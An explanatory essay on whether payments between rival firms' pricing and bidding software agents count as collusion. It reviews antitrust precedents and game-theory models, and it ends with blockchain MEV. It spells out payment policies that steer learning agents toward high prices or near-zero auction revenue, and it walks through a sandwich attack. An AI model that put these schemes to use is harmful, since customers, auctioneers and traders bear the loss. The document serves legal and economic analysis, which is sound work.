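# Payments between pricing and bidding agents: do antitrust precedents on information exchange and facilitating practices make them collusion?

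## Agreement, tacit collusion and the line between them

Firms increasingly use software to set prices and auction bids. The program chooses a price or bid, records the resulting profit, and adjusts its next choice. Economists call such a program an agent, and some have shown in theory that an agent, or the firm using it, can profit by paying a rival's agent to compete less aggressively.

Suppose one firm's agent pays another firm's agent a small sum after each round of sales, and prices gradually rise. Nobody at either firm has ever spoken to anybody at the other. Did the firms collude?

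In the United States, the answer depends on whether there was an agreement. Antitrust law treats rivals harshly if they agree to keep prices high, but mostly allows them to reach the same high prices by watching one another. Payments between agents fit neither description well. A payment looks much more like a deal than watching does, but there may be no moment when anyone agreed to one.

### What Section 1 forbids

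Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890 outlaws any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Violating it is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a company, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for a person. Customers who overpaid can also sue for three times the overcharge.

Contracts, combinations and conspiracies all require at least two parties, and courts treat the three terms as a single requirement: an agreement, meaning a joint commitment between separate firms. A court may infer that commitment from what the firms did. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a hotel-pricing case, the Third Circuit (the federal appeals court whose territory includes New Jersey) repeated the usual formulas, none of which requires a signature or even words: a "unity of purpose",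 a "meeting of minds", a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires at least two separate firms because, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Copperweld* (1984), the market loses some of the "independent centers of decisionmaking" that competition depends on when separate firms start acting together. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary were only ever one such center, so they cannot conspire with each other. The Court admitted that this leaves a "gap", because one big firm can do the same harm as two smaller firms acting together. Section 1 does not reach that firm's conduct, though the Act's separate ban on monopolization sometimes will.

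Whether businesses count as separate under Section 1 depends on who owns them and whose profits they pursue, more than on their legal form. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the league's 32 teams argued that they were a single enterprise when they licensed their logos through a company they had set up together. The Court unanimously rejected this argument because each team still had its own owner and pursued its own profits. By the same reasoning, payments between two programs that work for the same firm raise no Section 1 issue, but rivals remain separate firms even if they connect to the same system.

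After finding an agreement, a court must still decide whether it restrains trade unreasonably, because nearly every contract restrains trade somehow. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, under which a judge or jury studies the market and weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A few types of agreement, such as deals among competitors to fix prices or divide up markets, fall under the per se rule. They are illegal without proof of their effects, and the firms may not argue that they did some good. Liability then depends on whether the firms agreed, as Leslie (2025) points out in *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox*. If a firm's agent has been paying a rival's agent and the payments amount to price fixing, the firm cannot defend them by arguing that they also made its market run more smoothly.

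All this applies to buyers as well as sellers, because the wording of Section 1 does not limit it to sellers. Bidders who agree to keep their bids down restrain trade just as sellers do when they agree to keep prices up. Lawyers call a group of such bidders a bidding ring. Its members agree not to compete in an auction and share the gain, which harms whoever put the item up for sale.

### Two petrol stations

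In an invented example, two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each pays $3.00 a gallon for fuel, and each owner can read the other's sign. If both charge $3.10, each sells 1,000 gallons a day and makes $100. If both charge $3.40, drivers buy a little less, so each sells 900 gallons a day and makes $360.

Both stations now charge $3.40. If one owner cuts to $3.35, the other notices and matches the cut within the hour. The first owner gains about $11 in that hour, but from then on both stations charge $3.35 and make roughly $320 a day each, $40 less than before, so neither owner cuts. If the other owner failed to notice for a day, the one who cut would take nearly every car, sell 1,800 gallons and make $630.

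The owners reach $3.40 by the same kind of reasoning. One raises her price and waits. Her rival could stay at $3.10 and gain extra customers for a morning, but he knows that she will lower her price again if he does not follow. His choice is therefore between both stations charging $3.10 and both charging $3.40, so he follows. The Third Circuit's *Valspar Corporation v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours and Company* (2017) describes the same two steps among makers of a white pigment.

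This is tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level because each firm anticipates its rivals' reactions, without any agreement. Judges also call it conscious parallelism, or interdependence. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) lists three conditions for it. Rivals need a common understanding of the price, a way to notice departures from it and a credible way to punish them. Two stations with big signs on a quiet road can easily meet these conditions. If there were fifty stations spread over a city, the other owners would barely notice one owner's price cut.

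Drivers pay the extra 30 cents whether or not the station owners agreed to charge it. The law nevertheless prohibits the agreement and allows the same price increase without one, partly because no judge can sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react.

### Parallel conduct is lawful

The rule developed from a dispute about cinemas. The Crest, a modern theater in a shopping district six miles from downtown Baltimore, opened in 1949. Its owners asked each of the big film distributors separately for first-run pictures, but all of them refused and kept their new releases for eight downtown theaters. The distributors gave much the same reasons, chiefly that a suburban theater's potential audience was less than a tenth of a downtown theater's. A jury found for the distributors, even though the owners, who had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, could cite earlier rulings that the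 same distributors had conspired over the same sort of restriction elsewhere.

In *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The justices wrote that the crucial question was whether the refusals came from "independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express". A jury may infer an agreement from parallel behavior, but such behavior does not conclusively prove one and is not itself an offense.

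In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful" by which a few firms in effect share monopoly power. Liggett, which had pioneered cheap generic cigarettes, accused its rival Brown & Williamson of selling generics below cost to pressure Liggett into raising its own generic prices, so that the whole industry could keep charging high prices for the famous brands. The claim arose under a price discrimination statute, so the Court's description was not a ruling on Section 1, but courts have quoted it in Section 1 cases ever since.

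The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned in the opinion that tacit collusion is hard to keep up because firms have only "uncertain and ambiguous signals" to go on. A rival's price cut may be an attack, a response to weak demand, or a mistake. A payment that arrives after one particular price and not after another is much less ambiguous.

The last of the three cases is *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). After Congress opened local phone service to competition, customers sued the regional companies that dominated it, complaining that they had all obstructed newcomers in similar ways and stayed out of one another's territories. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the case before the customers could demand any internal documents. The majority held that a complaint must contain enough fact "to suggest that an agreement was made", and that parallel conduct plus an unsupported allegation of conspiracy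 is not enough. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, whether or not the others did.

The U.S. Supreme Court noted in a *Twombly* footnote that both sides accepted one kind of parallel conduct as enough to suggest a conspiracy. It consists of complex and unprecedented changes in pricing structure, made by several competitors at the very same time, for no other apparent reason. A plaintiff might well describe the sudden appearance of payments between rivals' agents in those terms.

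Despite the similar names, tacit *collusion* is legal and a tacit *agreement* is not, since the 1954 formula covers agreements "tacit or express". *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (2017) describes mere interdependence as "per se legal", however much it raises prices. But the Third Circuit conceded in *Valspar* that tacit agreement and interdependence are hard to tell apart, "if such differentiation is possible at all".

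### Plus factors

Conspirators hide their agreements by using code names and encrypted mail and by destroying records, so plaintiffs rarely have a confession or a memo. Leslie cites studies which suggest that authorities investigate or prosecute only about a tenth of price-fixing conspiracies. Without such direct evidence, plaintiffs begin with parallel conduct and add plus factors, meaning further evidence that lets a court infer an agreement. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, define plus factors more strictly, as actions and outcomes largely inconsistent with firms acting alone and largely consistent with explicit coordination. They criticize courts and commentators for listing plus factors without assessing how much each one proves.

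No official list exists. Courts have recognized dozens of factors over hundreds of opinions, and they are supposed to look at the whole bundle together. The Third Circuit sorts them under three heads:

- A motive to conspire. Here belong the features of a market that make a cartel worth having: few firms, high barriers to entry, interchangeable products, customers who will go on buying when the price rises.
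- Action against the firm's own interest, meaning conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, such as holding prices up while rooms or warehouses stand empty.
- Evidence of a traditional conspiracy: signs that the firms exchanged assurances or adopted a common plan, even if nobody can produce the meeting or the document.

When there are only a few sellers, having a motive and acting against immediate interest prove very little. Both petrol station owners have a motive, since they would rather make $360 a day than $100. Both also act against their immediate interest every day, because either could sell far more petrol by undercutting the other. But they would behave the same way with no agreement at all, so this evidence cannot help a jury decide whether they had one.

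*Valspar* shows how far this reasoning goes. Over twelve years, DuPont and the other big makers of titanium dioxide, the white pigment, announced 31 parallel price increases. Valspar, a large customer, put its overcharge at $176 million and thought it "inconceivable" that the firms had independently arrived at the same figures on the same dates so many times. The Third Circuit agreed that the announcements were not independent of one another but did not think this mattered, because in an oligopoly, a market with a handful of sellers, each firm is bound to take its rivals' moves into account. The judges wanted evidence of a traditional conspiracy, found too little of it, and ruled for DuPont without a trial. A federal court in Maryland had let a suit by other customers go forward on substantially the same record, so the line between agreement and tacit collusion is not a sharp one.

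Leslie thinks judges in cases like this have it backwards. Cartels are most likely where there are few sellers, because a small group can more easily reach an agreement and keep it secret, yet plaintiffs now find cartels hardest to prove in those markets. He also rejects the idea that firms in such markets have no need to conspire. By talking, they can negotiate a price and renegotiate it later, set up ways to enforce the terms, and make those terms explicit enough to prevent the misunderstandings that set off price wars. The argument persuasively explains why oligopolists hold secret meetings when they could simply watch each other, and real oligopolists do get caught holding such meetings. It is less helpful to a judge with an ambiguous record, since the fact that some firms conspire does not show that the firms in the case did.

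A payment that depends on how the other side priced would supply, without any meeting, some of what he lists as missing from interdependence.

Even in an oligopoly, some acts against self-interest can be evidence of agreement. The Third Circuit gives the example of a firm giving confidential price information to a rival, which is hard to explain as merely watching competitors. Whether paying a rival is similar evidence depends on the cases on payments between competitors.

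### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law can prohibit coordination even when firms have made no joint commitment. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as anticompetitive agreements between firms. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement, a definition that goes back to a 1972 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about dye makers. Roughly, it is enough that rivals had direct or indirect contact that reduced their uncertainty about one another's plans, and then continued doing business with that knowledge. Firms remain free to adapt to what they see competitors do, so the two petrol stations are as safe in Europe as in America if they rely only on each other's signs. For agents that pay each other, the first question under EU law would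 be whether a payment is a form of contact, which is easier to establish than a meeting of minds.

### Agents that learn from payoffs

A pricing agent is software that sets a firm's prices. A bidding agent is software that chooses a firm's bids in an auction, such as one for the advertising slot that opens each time someone loads a web page. An agent's user is the firm that deploys it and receives the resulting profits.

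Some agents follow fixed instructions, such as "stay one cent below the station across the road." Others learn, adjusting their prices or bids according to the payoffs they receive. The Third Circuit describes pricing software of this sort as learning by trial and error and by finding patterns in large amounts of data. A simple learning agent can try various bids and keep a table of the average profit from each. Suppose an advertising slot is worth $5 to the user, and the winner pays its own bid. A bid of $4 wins 60% of the time and earns $1 when it wins, an average of 60 cents a round. A bid of $3 wins only 40% of the time but earns $2 when it wins, an average of 80 cents. The agent shifts toward $3 but still tries other bids occasionally in case conditions have changed.

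Theorists often assume that an agent is no-regret, which means that over time it does about as well on average as the best single action would have done in hindsight. To make this exact, write u_t(a) for what action a would have earned in round t, and a_t for the action the agent actually took. Its regret after T rounds is

R_T = max_a Σ u_t(a) − Σ u_t(a_t),

with both sums running over all T rounds. The agent is no-regret if R_T / T falls to zero or below as T grows. If the bidding agent has made $700 after 1,000 rounds, and a steady $3 would have made $800, its regret is $100, or ten cents a round. A no-regret agent closes that gap in the long run, whatever its rivals do.

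In this procedure, the agent works from numbers, with no reference to a competitor or an agreement. If a rival adds money to the agent's payoff whenever the agent bids low, low bids score better and the agent makes more of them.

Software might drift into high prices through learning alone. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, writing in 2026, recalls a similar warning from the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who said in 1941 that firms which learn from experience will "sooner or later" behave "as though in combination". If that is all that happens, it is tacit collusion, and Section 1 does not reach it. But Hovenkamp also notes that the Act requires an agreement without specifying who has to do the agreeing, and a payment between agents goes beyond the learning Scitovsky described.

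In law, a payment between agents could be an information exchange, in which rivals share data on prices, costs, output or plans, directly or through a third party. A payment that varies with what each agent did can reveal a good deal about a rival's prices, and the OECD counts information passed through automated tools. The payment could also be a facilitating practice, which is conduct that makes it easier for rivals to coordinate, whether or not they have agreed to. Or it could be the agreement itself, with one side offering money for restraint and the other accepting by holding back and taking the money. A plaintiff who can show only an information exchange or a facilitating practice still has to prove an agreement, and may then face the rule of reason. If the payment is itself an agreement to raise a price or lower a bid, the per se rule could apply.

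## How one agent pays another to change what it learns

A learning agent adjusts its behavior to its payoffs, so a rival firm can steer it by paying it. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) found that when users of such agents are free to make these payments, at least one user gains by starting to pay in a wide range of games. In auctions, the bidders' gain comes out of the auctioneer's revenue.

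### Payment policies

The model has two stages. First, each user chooses a payment policy for its own agent. The policy sets how much the agent will pay each rival's agent after each possible outcome of a round. Then the agents play the same game repeatedly, setting prices or bidding, and make the payments their policies require after each round.

Let u_i be the profit that agent i makes from the market in a round, and p_ij the amount it pays to agent j. Its payoff for the round is

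v_i = u_i + Σ_j (p_ji − p_ij),

or market profit, plus payments received, minus payments made. The agent learns from v_i, and its user wants the long-run average of v_i to be as high as possible. Payments are never negative, so no agent can help itself to another's money, and none may exceed a large cap, M. No outside sponsor adds funds. Every payment comes out of the payer's own profits, which means that a user will pay only for a change in behavior worth more to it than the payment costs.

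The agents do not read the policies or work out why they receive money. However, someone at the firm using the agent decides that it will pay 25 cents whenever the rival bids zero, or approves software that does so. In the model, the users pick their policies separately and at the same time, each considering only its own profit. A person's decision to adopt a policy therefore does not settle whether the two firms have agreed to anything.

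A set of policies is an equilibrium if no user could earn more by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs. Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if it is an equilibrium for every user to pay nothing. Most of their theorems identify games that are not stable.

### Two sellers

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or low price every day. Each earns 5 if both price high and 3 if both price low. If their prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns 7 and the other earns 1.

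Without payments, a low price earns more whatever the rival does: 7 instead of 5 against a high price, and 3 instead of 1 against a low one. A game with these payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that no-regret agents in such games end up choosing the equivalent of the low price, so these two would each make 3. The owners of the two petrol stations did better because each foresaw that the other would match a price cut. A no-regret agent doesn't account for that reaction, because it takes the prices its rival actually charged as given.

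Now seller 1's user starts paying seller 2's agent 2.10 each day that agent prices high. The table shows the two sellers' payoffs, seller 1's first, when neither user pays, when only seller 1's user pays, and when both users pay on the same terms.

| Prices (seller 1, seller 2) | No payments | Only seller 1 pays | Both pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 5, 5 | 2.90, 7.10 | 5, 5 |
| High, low | 1, 7 | 1, 7 | 3.10, 4.90 |
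| Low, high | 7, 1 | 4.90, 3.10 | 4.90, 3.10 |
| Low, low | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

When only seller 1 pays, the payment makes a high price better for seller 2's agent whatever seller 1 charges, since the agent gets 7.10 instead of 7, or 3.10 instead of 3. Seller 1's agent still does better with a low price. The agents therefore settle on a low price for seller 1 and a high price for seller 2, so seller 1 keeps the customers. Seller 1 makes about 5 and seller 2 about 3.

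Seller 2's user is barely better off than before, but can copy the policy. Once both pay, a high price is the better choice for each agent whether the other prices high (5 against 4.90) or low (3.10 against 3), so each seller makes 5 and customers pay the high price. Each firm pays the other 2.10 a day, so the net balance between them is zero, and checking only that balance would not reveal the payments.

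Seller 2's user may not get the chance to copy the policy. In the prisoner's dilemmas that Kolumbus and colleagues analyze, one user can make all the payments and keep the larger share. Its policy also commits its own agent to pay the rival's agent the maximum, M, whenever its own agent prices high. The rival's user then cannot profitably pay that agent to price high, because its payments are also capped at M and would at most cancel the penalty.

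Kolumbus and colleagues also give an exact condition for when a single user gains by paying to move everyone to a new outcome. Let x be the outcome without payments, y the outcome that user i wants, and w the total profit of all the players. User i gains if

w(y) − w(x) > Σ_{j≠i} R_j(x, y),

where R_j(x, y) is the most that player j could earn when the others play their part in y, minus what player j earns under x. The increase in total profit has to be large enough to compensate everyone else for giving up their best reply.

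In the example, x is the outcome with two low prices and a total profit of 6. If seller 1 wants a low price for itself and a high one for its rival, the total rises by 2. Seller 2 can earn at most 3 against a low price, which it already earns, so the right-hand side is zero and seller 1 gains. If seller 1 wants two high prices, the total rises by 4. But seller 2 could earn 7 by undercutting a high price, 4 more than it earns now, which leaves no gain for seller 1. Neither user would pay alone for two high prices, so they reach that outcome only if both pay.

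With two players, every equilibrium of the payment game leaves both users at least as well off as they were without payments. A user who was doing worse could restore the original game by setting its own payments to return whatever it received. With three or more players, this guarantee fails because a user cannot refund a payment that two others make to each other. The guarantee also does not cover customers, who are not players in a pricing game and whose losses are not included in w.

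### Will both sides pay?

Economists studied promises like these before anyone applied them to learning agents. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; published 2005) models players who make binding public offers before playing a game once. Each offer has the form "if you do this, I will pay you that", and the players read one another's offers and reason about them.

Jackson and Wilkie show that players who can write any such contract often do not reach the outcome with the largest total payoff, because each player designs its offers to change the game in its own favor. In their model, two players will not settle on an outcome that gives either of them less than its solo payoff, which is the most that player could secure if it alone could make offers.

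Each of the two sellers can pay its rival 2 to price high and then undercut it, for a solo payoff of 7 − 2 = 5. Each also earns 5 when both price high, so that outcome just passes the test. If undercutting earned 8, the solo payoff would be 6, and each seller would rather pay for the other's high price while keeping its own price low. The arrangement with two high prices would then fail. Payments between rivals therefore do not automatically lead to the cartel outcome, even when they are free and binding.

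In Jackson and Wilkie's oligopoly examples, promised payments sometimes sustain collusion and sometimes don't. In the first example, two firms set prices and the one with the lower price takes the whole market. The firms can sustain the monopoly price if each promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts. Since neither undercuts, no money changes hands, and an investigator who looked for transfers would find none.

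In the second example, the firms choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is a constant a minus their total output. If only one firm could make offers, it would secure at least a²/5. When both can, they would need at least 2a²/5 in total, which is more than the monopoly profit of a²/4, so they cannot sustain the monopoly profit.

Adding players makes the promises more powerful, even though small groups usually collude more easily. Suppose a player tries to rule out one of its own actions by promising to pay every other player M if it takes that action. A lone opponent can undo this by promising to pay M back. With two opponents, undoing the promise costs 2M, but the one who tries receives only M. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, side payments can support any combination of actions that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of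 the original game. That includes the monopoly output, which two firms could not sustain.

### Second-price auctions

The most extreme result in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* relies on the same kind of promise. It concerns auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder in such an auction can do no better than bid its own value for the item, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5 and both bid those values, the first wins every round and pays 0.5.

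Learning agents cost the auctioneer money here even without payments between them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated five million rounds with these values in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*. The agents used multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, and the winner paid about 0.27 on average. The weaker bidder's agent loses and earns nothing whether it bids 0.1 or 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer the higher bid. It keeps bidding various amounts between 0 and 0.5, and those losing bids set the price.

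With payments, the stronger bidder's user can bring the price down to zero. The user adopts a policy under which its agent pays the rival's agent a small amount, say 0.01, when its own bid is exactly 1 and the rival bids zero. When its own bid is anything other than 1, the agent pays the rival's agent a large sum M, say 5, whatever the rival bids.

Any bid other than 1 now costs the stronger bidder's agent 5, far more than the item could earn it, so it learns to bid 1. The rival's agent can then win only by bidding more than 1 for an item worth 0.5. If it loses, it earns 0.01 for a bid of zero and nothing for a positive bid, so it learns to bid zero. The second-highest bid is now zero, so the winner pays the auctioneer nothing. The stronger bidder's user makes 0.99 a round, the weaker bidder's user makes 0.01, and the auctioneer earns only what it collected while the agents were still learning.

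The weaker bidder accepts a small payment to stop making positive bids because it was going to lose anyway, and those bids neither cost it money nor earned it any.

M, by contrast, keeps the stronger bidder's agent from learning to bid low. With the rival bidding zero, that agent would win for free with nearly any bid, so it might drift down to bids the rival could beat. The rival's user might also pay it to bid low. The promise to pay M prevents both, even though the agent stops paying it once it has learned to bid 1. M works as a bond, a penalty the user imposes on itself, and the law on facilitating practices has to address such penalties.

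When there are three or more bidders, a rival's user who wanted to pay the agent to bid low would have to refund nearly all of M while receiving only its own share. With a single rival, the bond holds because Kolumbus and colleagues cap everyone's payments at M. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, a lone opponent could promise to return M and add more. Under the cap, the rival can at most restore the agent to where it started, and the agent will still choose only bids that win almost every time.

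Kolumbus and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with zero revenue exists and that paying each other nothing is not an equilibrium. The result holds for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ, and for any no-regret algorithm. They do not show that users would end up in the zero-revenue equilibrium rather than another.

### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, which makes collusion harder. Kolumbus and Nisan studied agents with mean-based algorithms, a large class of learning rules that rarely pick an action whose past results are clearly worse than another's. They proved that if such agents converge, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays about the other bidder's value. With values of 1 and 0.5, the price is 0.5, the higher-value bidder makes 0.5 and the other makes nothing. Users cannot do better by giving their agents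 a false value for the item. Theorists had known since 2016 that lower bids could also satisfy the no-regret condition, but according to Kolumbus and colleagues nobody had found a natural process that led to them.

If the stronger bidder's agent (agent 1) pays the weaker bidder's agent (agent 2) an amount η every time agent 2 bids zero, agent 2 can make η for certain. Agent 2 will then never bid more than 0.5 − η, because winning at a higher price would earn it less than η. Agent 1 never has to bid more than that either, but it can't bid zero every time, since agent 2 would then win with a tiny bid and make nearly 0.5. Both agents therefore keep varying their bids between zero and 0.5 − η.

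How often they make each bid follows from the fact that an agent goes on using several bids only if all of them earn the same. Let F(x) be the probability that agent 1 bids x or less. Agent 2 makes 0.5 − x when it wins with a bid of x, and η when it bids zero, so

F(x) · (0.5 − x) = η.

Let G(x) be the same probability for agent 2. Agent 1 can win for certain by bidding 0.5 − η, which earns it 0.5 + η before it makes any payment. Its other bids have to match that:

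G(x) · (1 − x) = 0.5 + η.

User 1's average profit is then 0.5 + η(0.5 − η). If η is close to zero, the payment changes little, and if it is close to 0.5, the payment uses up nearly all the savings. User 1 does best at η = 0.25, with a profit of 0.5625. User 2 makes 0.25, because every bid its agent uses earns the same as the payment. Agent 1 now bids zero half the time and agent 2 does so three quarters of the time, and neither bids above 0.25.

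Because agent 1 sometimes bids zero, agent 2 wins about 18% of the rounds. Whenever it does, the item goes to a bidder who values it at 0.5 rather than 1. The average loss is 0.18 × 0.5, or about 0.09 of the total value of 1. This is close to the worst case, since Kolumbus and colleagues calculate that the loss peaks at 8.96% when the weaker bidder's value is about 51% of the stronger one's. Whatever value remains after the bidders have taken their profits is the auctioneer's revenue:

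1 − 0.09 − 0.5625 − 0.25 ≈ 0.10.

| Average per round | No payments | Agent 1 pays 0.25 for a bid of zero |
|---|---|---|
| User 1's profit | 0.50 | 0.5625 |
| User 2's profit | 0 | 0.25 |
| Auctioneer's revenue | 0.50 | about 0.10 |
| Value lost | 0 | about 0.09 |

The auctioneer loses 0.40 a round, and the two bidders together gain about 0.31. Most of that gain goes to the weaker bidder, although the stronger one set up the payment.

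Kolumbus and colleagues checked the theory by simulating 100,000 first-price auctions with these values and this payment, using agents that learn by Hedge, a version of multiplicative weights. The bids closely followed the predicted pattern. In further runs with other pairs of values, each agent won about as often as the theory predicts, and other learning algorithms gave similar results. The simulation matters especially for the revenue figure, because the proof establishes how often each agent makes each bid and how much each user earns, but not how often the weaker bidder wins. That also depends on whether the two agents' bids move together, which they do.

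The auctioneer's revenue falls to 0.10 when one user adopts its best simple policy and the other pays nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium with two bidders, both users are better off and the auctioneer is worse off than without payments, but they do not prove that revenue falls this far when both users choose their policies strategically. User 1 must make at least 0.5625 in any equilibrium, because it can always refund what it receives and use the policy above. Since the total value is 1, less than 0.4375 remains for the auctioneer, against 0.50 without payments. This guaranteed loss is much smaller than the loss in the worked example.

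### What the results assume

The revenue results for first-price auctions cover only two bidders. With more bidders, Kolumbus and colleagues prove that the strongest bidder still gains by paying the second strongest, but the gain can be very small. Suppose a third bidder values the item at 0.4. Lowering the second agent's bids to zero no longer helps user 1, because the third agent would start to win, so user 1 pays to lower them only to 0.4. By their formulas, the best payment shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, and user 1's gain falls from 0.0625 a round to about 0.004. User 1 could also pay the third agent, but they do not calculate the result. The second-price theorem does not have this weakness, since a user there can pay almost nothing to buy off any number of rivals who have no chance of winning.

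These auctions also sell one item per round, always the same, and the bidders' values never change. Real advertising slots differ from one page view to the next, and a bidder may be strong in one round and weak in another. Such a bidder has more to lose by bidding zero and would presumably charge more to do so.

The policies stay fixed while the agents learn, but this period can be short. Automated agents can take part in thousands or even millions of auctions an hour, so the simulation's 100,000 rounds might take a morning. The assumption that the agents are no-regret also has some support. Kolumbus and Nisan cite two studies of large advertising auctions in which bids were broadly consistent with no-regret learning, though those studies do not cover payments between bidders.

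Full information is a more demanding assumption. To choose the payment of 0.25, user 1 has to know that the item is worth 0.5 to its rival. Its agent must also be able to tell when the rival has bid zero, but bidders in a sealed auction often cannot see losing bids. A user might learn the rival's value by experimenting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, prove that someone who watches no-regret agents play and pays them according to their actions can work out all their payoffs in a reasonable number of rounds, and can then steer them to a chosen equilibrium. A competing bidder would have a harder time, because the payer in their model is an outsider who sees every move and can send the agents signals.

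Someone also has to find a good policy. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to both its own actions and payments that depend on the outcome. A computer can find the best commitment efficiently when there is one follower, but the problem is NP-complete when two or more followers respond at the same time, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This is less of an obstacle than it appears, because both auction policies fit in a sentence or two and a user can profit without finding the best possible rule.

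Finally, everyone in the model pays what they promised. Jackson and Wilkie mention several ways to ensure this, including reputation, a deposit with a third party and a contract that courts will enforce. They add that a court might not enforce a promise that depends only on the promisor's own action, because the other side has given nothing in return. The bond in the second-price auction is almost a promise of this kind, so anyone using it would probably need a deposit or software that pays automatically.

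### Agents that learn whom to pay

In all of these models, a user, or a player standing in for one, writes the payment rule. Researchers have also built agents that learn the rule themselves. This is difficult because paying a rival lowers an agent's profit immediately, while the benefit arrives only after the rival has gone through many rounds of learning. An ordinary learning agent that is able to give money may therefore never connect the payment with the benefit.

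Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, got around this by having the paying agent model how the recipient learns. Each agent has two components, one that chooses its actions and one that sets the rewards it gives other agents for theirs. After the agents play, the recipients update their behavior using everything they earned, including the rewards, and the agents play again. The paying agent then measures how its rewards changed the recipients' behavior and how that change affected its own earnings. It adjusts the rewards in the direction that raises those earnings, net of the cost of giving them.

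Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents reach mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also tested the agents in a game where one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another gives up 1 to pull a lever. Ordinary learning agents never made a positive return. The agents with learned rewards consistently found the best solution, in which one pulls the lever and the other pays it to do so.

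Yang and colleagues present this as progress toward cooperation, but for two sellers in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation means that both charge the high price. The rewards in these experiments are not quite transfers of profit, because the giver counts the cost as a separate penalty whose weight the researchers can set. Still, a firm using such an agent would only have to let it spend money, whereas the Kolumbus model leaves a person to choose the payment policy.

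More recent designs give money a larger role. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a virtual currency for agents that delegate tasks to one another. An agent's balance summarizes its past dealings, so the others can respond to how it has behaved without storing every round.

Language models can use payments without any of this special training. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025, each told to maximize its own points, play four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. In single rounds of the unmodified games, the models nearly always acted selfishly and achieved on average 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. When they could sign contracts under which players paid each other according to their actions, that rose to 80%. A further calculation added competitive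 pressure, with models that earned more gradually displacing those that earned less, and the figure with contracts came close to 100%.

The models usually gave their own gain as the reason for cooperating under a contract. But a contract in these experiments took effect only after the models had proposed terms and voted on them, whereas a payment policy in the Kolumbus model takes effect as soon as one user adopts it.

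## Where deployed agents can already pay one another

As of December 2026, there is no public record of one firm's pricing or bidding agent paying a rival's agent to compete less. Kolumbus and colleagues write that one can "easily imagine" such payments, but they don't report finding any in use. The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no firm makes these payments, since a firm that did would have good reason to keep quiet about them.

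The technology agents need to pay one another already exists. Trading bots on blockchains make payments that depend on what happens in a market, and other agents spend money online without a person approving each purchase. But in the known cases, the payments are for services, not for a competitor's restraint.

### Paying for a place in a block

A blockchain is a shared ledger to which a network of computers adds transactions in batches, called blocks. Traditional exchanges often process orders first come, first served, but a blockchain has no single queue, so whoever assembles a block can choose the order of its transactions. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the most that someone can earn by reordering, inserting or leaving out transactions.

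Suppose a trader wants to spend $100 on a token at a decentralized exchange, a program that sets its prices by formula. The exchange holds $1,000 and 1,000 tokens, and its formula keeps the product of the two numbers at 1,000,000. If nobody interferes, the trader's $100 raises the exchange's dollars to 1,100, so its tokens must fall to 909.1 and the trader receives 90.9 tokens.

But the order first waits in a public pool, where a bot finds it. The bot buys $100 worth of tokens just before the trader does. It gets the 90.9 tokens that the trader would have received, and its purchase pushes up the price, so the trader gets only 75.8. Just after the trader buys, the bot sells its tokens for $118, a profit of $18 before fees. Traders call this a sandwich attack.

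The attack works only if the three transactions go through in that order, so the bot's owner, known as a searcher, pays to secure that order. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a study by the EU's securities markets regulator, describes this process on Ethereum, the blockchain with the best data. Searchers send their bundles of transactions, with sealed bids, to specialists called builders. Each builder assembles the most profitable block it can and offers it, through an intermediary, to the proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add a block. The proposer picks the most profitable offer. If such a bundle fails, the blockchain reverses all of it, so the searcher isn't left holding tokens it cannot sell.

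Competition forces searchers to give most of their gain to proposers. According to ESMA, they often pay proposers 90% or more of their MEV revenue. At 90%, the bot in the example would pay about $16 and keep less than $2.

The sums are large but hard to measure. ESMA reports one estimate that Ethereum's validators, the group from which proposers come, received about $1.1 billion between September 2022 and June 2024, including ordinary fees as well as MEV. That equals about 0.12% of the trading on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges over the same period. On Solana, another blockchain, a single program made $13.4 million from 1.55 million sandwich attacks in 30 days.

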